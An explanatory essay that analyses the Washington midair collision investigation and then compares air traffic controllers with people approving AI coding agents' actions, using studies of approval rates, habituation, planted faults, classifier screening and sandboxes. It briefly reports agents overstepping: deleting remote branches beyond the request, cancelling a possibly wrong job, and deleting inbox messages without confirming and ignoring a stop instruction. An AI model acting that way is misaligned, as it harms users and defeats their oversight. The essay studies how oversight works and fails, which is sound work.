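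The instructor answered almost immediately. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out another aircraft. He never pointed the jet out to his pilot, though they had discussed other traffic earlier in the flight. In the 47 seconds before the controller's call, he had reported their position, corrected the pilot's altitude and pointed out a crane. He also had good reason to expect the traffic to land on runway 1, since only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound landings in the previous year had used runway 33.

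The controller's second call gave the instructor a chance to correct the mistake. But the controller asked whether he had the jet in sight without saying where to look, and a pilot watching the wrong aircraft could sincerely answer yes. By then the jet was to the helicopter's left, outside the goggles' field of view for anyone looking straight ahead, and hard to pick out against the city lights. Because the two aircraft were on a collision course, the jet hardly moved across the windscreen.

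The controller then told the crew to pass behind the jet. At the same moment, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the crucial words. The instructor's reply didn't repeat the instruction, but it did include the request for visual separation that controllers normally wanted. The controller approved the request and was talking to another airliner when the helicopter and the jet collided.

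The instructor's last remarks suggest that he still had the wrong aircraft in mind. He told his pilot to come left because they were towards the middle of the river, and said this was probably why the controller was asking. Moving left would have taken the helicopter further from traffic heading for runway 1.

### The conflict alert and the safety alert

The conflict alert started 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller called the helicopter six seconds later. He recalled noticing the problem during his scan, so the alert may not have prompted him. Such alerts were common at the tower. The tone was audible in 18 of the controller's transmissions during the last half-hour, though some of these transmissions picked up the same alert. The tone was also the same for minor and severe conflicts. Wilson listed desensitisation as a concern, but a six-second response is weak evidence that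 this controller had become slow to react.

His choice of words is easier to criticise. Under FAA rules he should have issued a safety alert, which gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, tells the pilot to turn, climb or descend immediately. The NTSB thinks either crew could have avoided the collision if they had received such an alert. This is plausible, since a small change of altitude would have been enough, but the crews would have had only about 15 seconds to act. The NTSB also points out that asking a familiar question takes less mental effort than working out a direction, a distance and an escape manoeuvre.

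The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, although the rules for visual separation require this when aircraft are converging. The jet's collision avoidance system announced "Traffic" about 20 seconds before impact, but the jet was too low for the system to advise a climb or descent. The crew seem to have seen the helicopter only about a second before the collision.

### How busy the controller was

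Twenty minutes before the collision, the controller was handling eight aircraft. The number rose to 10, fell to eight and then rose to 12. His own transmissions increased from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 in the last three minutes. During the final two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds, which was nearly the same pace as at Los Angeles in 1991.

Radio calls took up 72 of those 120 seconds. This left 48 seconds of silence, or four seconds for each aircraft, although he could also look at traffic while speaking.

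The controller told investigators that he began to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. He considered asking for a separate helicopter controller, but a helicopter left the area and the work became manageable. He said he would have asked if he had received two more helicopters. Traffic built up again within a few minutes, when he had the least time to arrange for help.

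The supervisor remembered the evening differently, rating its complexity at 2 out of 5 and saying that the tower had been working one helicopter at a time. Radar recordings show up to five on the controller's frequency. The NTSB concluded that almost two and a half hours in the supervisor's position had probably made him less alert, citing research on long periods of monitoring. It also called him complacent. The first explanation has experimental support, but calling him complacent adds little to the observation that he had not noticed the traffic building up.

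An assistant was supposed to help the controller watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB says she should have watched the traffic first and finished her notes later. That would have been better, but note-taking was a normal part of her job, and she would have needed to recognise that it should wait during these two minutes.

Heavy traffic helps explain why the controller didn't warn the jet's crew, but not why he approved visual separation so early, which the tower did routinely. He intended to give the warning, but judged from the two aircraft's speeds that the jet would land before the helicopter reached its path. He then turned to an airliner that had to take off before the jet arrived. In Hollnagel's terms, he queued the warning, and then ran out of time to give it.

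The pilot's assurance made the delay seem safe. Visual separation had worked so often that the controller expected it to work again. Wilson explained that this expectation makes it harder to notice when a pilot isn't doing what he said he would.

If the positions had been split, one controller would have had seven airliners and the other five helicopters. The NTSB thinks the helicopter's crew might then have received an earlier and better warning. But some controllers preferred the combined position in light traffic because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague and could build a fuller picture of the traffic. A separate helicopter controller would probably also have approved visual separation, given how common it was. The main benefit of splitting the positions would have come in the next minute and a half, when a controller with fewer aircraft could have checked whether the helicopter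 was going to pass behind the jet.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters

Data on close encounters between airliners and helicopters existed long before the accident. Analysts working with the FAA's data-sharing programme later reviewed 944,179 commercial operations at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted these encounters.

| Distance apart | Encounters | Per month |
|---|---|---|
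| Less than 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 |
| Less than 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 |
| Less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 |

The 15,214 encounters include the 210 and the 85. All of them were closer than the normal radar standard allows, but most were probably legal, because visual separation has no minimum distance. The radar data don't show when controllers were using visual separation. The total is therefore a measure of how much the airport depended on people keeping aircraft apart by sight.

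Pilots who had seen the other aircraft could pass close to it safely, and none of these encounters ended in a collision. This made it easy to conclude that pilots were good at avoiding each other, but 39 months without a collision is weak evidence about a risk this rare. If the arrangement led to one collision every ten years on average, there would still be about a 72 per cent chance of no collision in 39 months.

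The closest encounters are more informative. As a rough illustration, suppose that the distances in the group of 85 were spread evenly, and that two aircraft collide if they pass within 75 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. One encounter in 200 would then be a collision (a twentieth of the horizontal range times a tenth of the vertical range). At 26 such encounters a year, there would be about one collision every eight years. The true risk was presumably lower, because pilots avoid aircraft they can see and the route was meant to keep helicopters low. Even so, this estimate could have been made before the accident, and it would have been a good reason to investigate.

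Other measures didn't show an unusual risk at the airport. Between 2020 and 2025, airliners there received 13.9 resolution advisories (instructions from the collision avoidance system to climb or descend) per 10,000 flights, which ranked the airport 114th out of 257 and was well below the national average of 21.7. But the system doesn't issue these instructions close to the ground, where helicopters passed under landing jets. About half of the airliners using the airport also didn't record the system's milder traffic warnings for later analysis.

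Few people reported close calls. Of the more than 16,000 voluntary reports that airline pilots filed about the airport in under five years, 85 described close calls with helicopters. The Army found no near-miss reports from its own crews for the area. The airline that operated the jet, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all said they had not identified a raised risk of collision there. Each had only part of the data, and the FAA didn't routinely combine its records of how close aircraft came to each other.

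After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members of the group described the proposal to investigators, but the NTSB could not obtain any document recording it or a reply. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office left them off because its specifications reserved hotspots for places on the ground. The FAA also could not produce records of the annual chart reviews that its rules required.

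The NTSB described the growing reliance on visual separation as a "gradual normalization", much like the change Vaughan found among space shuttle engineers. In this case, though, some of the people doing the work had objected. The people who could have moved the route had a record of many uneventful flights, and changing it would have been a burden.

### An altitude limit that didn't keep aircraft apart

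Many Army pilots believed they were safe from landing jets if they stayed below Route 4's 200-foot limit. The FAA had never designed the route to keep helicopters separated from jets, and the tower's operations manager said most of its controllers knew this. Pilots were therefore relying on the route and on warnings from controllers, who were relying on pilots to look for other aircraft.

The helicopter was struck at about 278 feet, but its crew probably thought they were below 200. Its altimeters measured air pressure, and several small errors, each within tolerance, could add up to more than 100 feet. Fittings for external fuel tanks increased the error, but the Army's manual for this model didn't include a correction. Tests on three similar helicopters in the same battalion found a discrepancy of about 100 feet.

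This error was common. Of 523 helicopter flights through that part of Route 4 in the 13 months up to the accident, 260 went above the limit at some point. Army and FAA standards also allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude, more than the gap between a helicopter at the limit and a jet on the normal path. The NTSB found that neither organisation had noticed that the limit was incompatible with these tolerances.

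With a correct altimeter, the helicopter might have flown lower and avoided this particular collision. But 75 feet is a dangerously small gap between a jet and a helicopter in gusty wind, and it would be even smaller with a jet slightly below its normal path.

### The probable cause

The NTSB listed the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to an approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of collision. In the same sentence, the NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow".

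The NTSB then named the helicopter crew's failure to keep their distance from the jet, the tower team's loss of awareness under the workload of the combined positions, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew about altimeter errors. Contributing factors included the airport's arrival rate, airlines' scheduling and the limits of the warning equipment on both aircraft.

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings, so many that every failure can seem equally important. One way to rank them is to ask what would have happened if only one had been different. If helicopters had been unable to use Route 4 during landings on runway 33, this collision could not have happened, regardless of who was in the tower or what the pilots saw. A separate helicopter controller or a clearer warning would have made it less likely. The controller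 could have done better in the last two minutes, but he was using a method that his tower taught and depended on, at a crossing that other people had designed.

### What the FAA changed

The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the accident. On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It also stopped aircraft from using runway 33 during certain helicopter operations nearby. By January 2026 it had removed Routes 4 and 6 altogether, adjusted other routes and zones to keep helicopters away from airliners, and created a new helicopter transition with a defined width.

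With these changes, pilots no longer have to pick out the right light. But helicopter operators have lost a direct route past the airport, and tower controllers can't always use the second runway to create gaps.

The airport also accepts fewer arrivals. On 21 February 2025 the FAA cut the hourly limit for good-weather landings to the north from 36 to 30, and the lower limit was still in force when the NTSB finished its report in January 2026. That is lower than the 32 that the approach facility had requested in 2023. For landings to the south, the FAA cut the limit from 32 to 30, although the facility had asked for 28.

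Airlines could still schedule up to 67 take-offs and landings an hour. If half of those were landings, there would be 33 or 34, so the extra spacing would delay some passengers in a fully booked hour. The NTSB recommended limiting the number of flights scheduled in each half-hour, because airlines tended to bunch their flights.

Better timing may recover some of this capacity. Software for spacing arrivals by time had been at the approach facility for 10 to 12 years, but the FAA had never activated it, citing budget constraints and other priorities. The FAA began using it partially in October 2025 and expected full use by March 2026.

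The FAA finished a nationwide audit of helicopter charts in November 2025. In a January 2026 memorandum, it set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the necessary updates and planned to publish stricter rules for designing helicopter routes in December 2026. The NTSB has recommended regular scenario-based training in the limits of visual separation. It has also recommended that supervisors log their reasons whenever they combine another position with local control.

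### Points of disagreement

The FAA and the NTSB had disagreed for years about two possible safeguards, the first of which was training. After two mid-air collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA to teach controllers using those accidents as case studies. In one of them, a controller had told a fighter pilot to turn if he didn't see the other aircraft, and the pilot spent part of the time left before the collision looking for it. The FAA declined to use the cases, saying that its own course in threat and error management was more useful. When investigators asked the Washington controllers about threat and error management, none of them recognised the term.

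The other was ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to pilots. As late as November 2024, the FAA maintained that its existing requirements were adequate. At the NTSB's hearing in 2025, a senior FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the equipment wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions. According to the NTSB, ADS-B In could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the one they received. The Black Hawk's crew had tablets that could show the same kind of information, but Army pilots rarely looked at them on the low-level routes and couldn't hear the alerts through their helmets.

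The tower's supervisor and the NTSB also disagreed about whether traffic that night justified a separate helicopter controller. The radar count supports the NTSB's view. But splitting the positions more often requires more people, and the tower's fully qualified controllers available for duty fell from 25 at the time of the accident to 20 in January 2026, with several others still in training.

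## People who approve the actions of AI agents

The Washington controller approved visual separation on a pilot's word that he had the jet in sight, as the tower routinely did. People who work with AI agents often make similar decisions. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Before some of these actions, it stops and asks a person for approval. Most of the evidence on how people respond comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

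### What a full check requires

The best-documented agent is Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic makes for programming. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published by Anthropic, describes Claude Code's original default, which required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). The program pauses and displays the command or edit, and the reviewer can allow it, refuse it, or turn off approval requests for commands of that kind.

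A reviewer making a full check has to work out what the action will actually do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if an agent writes a script and runs it, the check must cover the script and not just the short command that starts it.

The reviewer also has to compare the action with what they asked for. In an example based on Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

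A reviewer checks an agent's code edit by reading the changed lines and trying cases that the requirements mention but the tests may not cover. A purchase is easier to check because comparing the item and price with the original request takes no technical knowledge.

An approval request may not contain the information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and counts user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

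A long session can produce hundreds of requests, and fully checking 200 of them at one minute each would take more than three hours.

### How often people approve

Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

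These figures cover only the requests that people still see. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experience may not explain all of this difference, since people who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

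More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). The interruptions show that people are paying some attention, but not that they would catch a harmful action.

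Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend among people reviewing finished code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) written by agents. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

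Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

Fewer studies report how long people spend on each request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. The requests were in plain language, and a shell command would take longer to understand.

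In surveys, many programmers admit to taking shortcuts. In a survey of 107 people in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64 per cent of the 203 developers they surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review.

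Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents.

### What an approval rate cannot show

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are approving actions without reading them. Anthropic argues that a rate of 97 per cent suggests many users are doing so, and they may be, but careful reviewers could also have a high rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of actions, only a tenth of a percentage point less than someone who approves everything and catches no harmful actions.

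Under the same assumption, users who refuse 3 per cent of requests turn down 30 in every 1,000, of which at most one is harmful. They must be refusing the rest for other reasons, such as a clumsy method or a change of mind. The rejection rate for plans may be higher because people read plans more closely, or because plans need changing more often.

A better measure is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, but this is hard to estimate from ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to handle about 20,000 requests to see 20 harmful ones. Researchers therefore plant faults and measure how often people notice them.

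### How many planted faults people catch

In the largest such experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

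The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But any bias would have to be very large to reduce a good catch rate to 13.6 per cent. The decline within sessions is harder to interpret, because the testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the quickest to click.

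In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed more of what reviewers do. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants had to get a passing result before finishing, but the instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

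They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39 per cent). They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79 per cent of the tasks in which they failed to fix the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond running the required tests, but often it couldn't have revealed the defect.

In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of a defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise it.

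Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that searching longer helps, since people who find a defect also need time to fix it.

Reviewers can struggle to judge correctness even when they know that is their job. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident about both. Adding explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit.

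People in Yan's experiment did better. Their simulated assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of the extra actions. Some of their approvals of extra actions may have been deliberate, since 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

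| Study | Fault | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine requests | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code defect that passes the tests | 39% |
| Kaufman and Murali | Incorrect assertion | 49% |
| Yan | Action beyond the request, seven in 18 | 60% |

People did worst in the experiment with the rarest fault, which was also the experiment most like ordinary work. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but they give little reason to expect that people would catch most harmful actions if only one action in 1,000 were harmful.

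### Shortcuts in review

Approval by pattern means approving an action because it resembles earlier acceptable ones, without examining what it will do. It is a form of Hollnagel's rule "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y". The students who judged new pairs of aircraft by familiar ones did something similar. Anthropic's testers may have approved the dangerous command this way after a series of harmless ones, although fatigue would also explain why they got worse.

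*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers and identifies four other rules of thumb for reviewing an agent's work. The developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, looked over summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. These and other habits closely match Hollnagel's rules.

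| Hollnagel's rule | What reviewers reported |
|---|---|
| "It looks fine" | Glancing over function names or the agent's summary |
| "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | Accepting code because the tests passed |
| "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide" | Trusting the agent's use of an unfamiliar library |
| "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | Checking less once the agent had done well for a while |
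| "It is not really important" | Making less effort on a low-stakes task |
| "Doing it this way is much quicker" | Giving blanket permission to avoid constant clicking |

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the four rules are "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations", which is almost exactly Hollnagel's position. One of them had at first seen the rules as risky shortcuts. The interviews show why developers use the rules but not how often the rules fail. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks.

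Relying on tests is reasonable when the tests are good. It is riskier when the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, because the same misunderstanding may affect both. One of Dissanayake's participants asked the agent to generate tests and then ran them, which may not have been an independent check.

Relying on the assumption that "it will be checked later by someone else" is riskier for actions than for code. A developer may approve commands quickly because they or a colleague will review the finished code, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in that code. Wu and colleagues found that careful code reviewers weren't much more careful about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, and the difference wasn't statistically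 significant.

### How reviewers differ from controllers

Controllers train for years and need a licence, while anyone can approve an agent's actions. Programming skill seems to help people review an agent's work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners in the programming language resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent, although these groups were small. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so using an agent every day may not teach people to review its work.

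Controllers also see the traffic themselves, on radar or through a window, while a reviewer may know only what the agent reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62.6 per cent of respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. However, the controllers in Brazil relied on a displayed level that no crew had confirmed, and a programmer can inspect the changed files directly. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the changes line by line were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review.

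The Finnish controllers, who caught nearly all the wrong readbacks that observers noticed, also had the advantage of knowing what the pilot should read back, because they had just given the instruction themselves. Someone who asks an AI agent for a result and then reviews its commands often doesn't know which commands should produce that result.

In other ways, the reviewer's job is easier, because the agent waits for approval, while an aircraft keeps moving as the controller thinks. The reviewer could read the script, ask a colleague or come back the next day. They feel time pressure mostly because they want to finish the work, and an agent that needs constant attention saves them less time. One programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

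People who approve an AI agent's actions can take more time to decide, yet in some experiments they still miss most of the faults. This is hard to explain if shortcuts depend on urgency. Hollnagel's broader claim that people also save effort when they expect no trouble fits these reviewers better.

The pause for approval protects the user only if the software enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. Users who switch to automatic approval also give up the pause, and their job becomes more like that of the controllers who monitored passively and noticed conflicts late in heavy traffic.

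Reviewers can often undo a mistake, too, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, whereas a controller can't undo a collision. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. Its own model classified the actions, and a reversible action may still do damage if nobody notices it in time. Even so, the figure suggests that reviewers could safely give many actions less attention than controllers give to a clearance.

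### Remedies and their costs

Checking every request takes many hours for each harmful action caught when such actions are rare. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on each request and catches 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones needs about 16 hours for each one caught. A reviewer who spends a full minute and catches all of them needs about 17 hours, so the quicker check saves almost no time per harmful action caught.

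#### Fewer requests

An obvious remedy is to ask less often, and Yan tested two ways to do this. In one group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in this group spent 120 seconds instead of 142, but they blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, slightly fewer than people who saw every request.

Another group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of requests to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably shorter. These participants blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far.

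The rules were rarely too permissive. People chose "ask" for 81 per cent of them, but then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who saw every request. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment doesn't show why they approved more. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to the group that wrote rules after random assignment had ended.

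#### Automated screening

Another remedy is to have a second AI model check the agent's actions. Anthropic's system, auto mode, lets low-risk actions through and sends the rest to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so it doesn't rely on them as a human reviewer might. Its first stage is quick and deliberately strict, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags.

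On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the system blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

At these rates, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the system would block about four harmless actions in every 1,000 and would usually block the harmful one. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about five requests instead of 1,000, and roughly one in six would be harmful. But nobody would review the harmful actions the system missed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before, which is much like approval by pattern.

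In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison points out that it still missed 11 per cent, but accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

Adding the human testers as a second check would have helped very little. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the commands. Similarly, a second air traffic controller who skips the same checks as the first is likely to miss the same errors.

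Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

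Stricter screening blocks more good work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes to scientific software. Fixed checks and the AI model chosen as reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. The reviewer caught 46 of the 47 defects that reached it but also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. If one change in 100 were defective, the reviewer would reject about 57 of the 99 sound ones, and someone would have to check the rejected changes to find them.

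#### Feedback on missed faults

People can also improve when they learn what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

The extra caution that follows an obvious failure may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative and worth testing in a larger experiment. If the effect is real, an employer would have to plant faults regularly to keep reviewers alert, which would take time away from real work.

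#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can work freely but can't reach the user's other files or the network. It limits the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices the mistake. Some programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they paid less attention to approval requests when the agent was in a sandbox, which is sensible if the isolation works.

According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the user's own machine break the isolation. A sandbox is therefore most useful for work that the agent can finish inside it. To send an email or buy a ticket, an agent has to act outside the sandbox, and those actions are among the hardest to undo.
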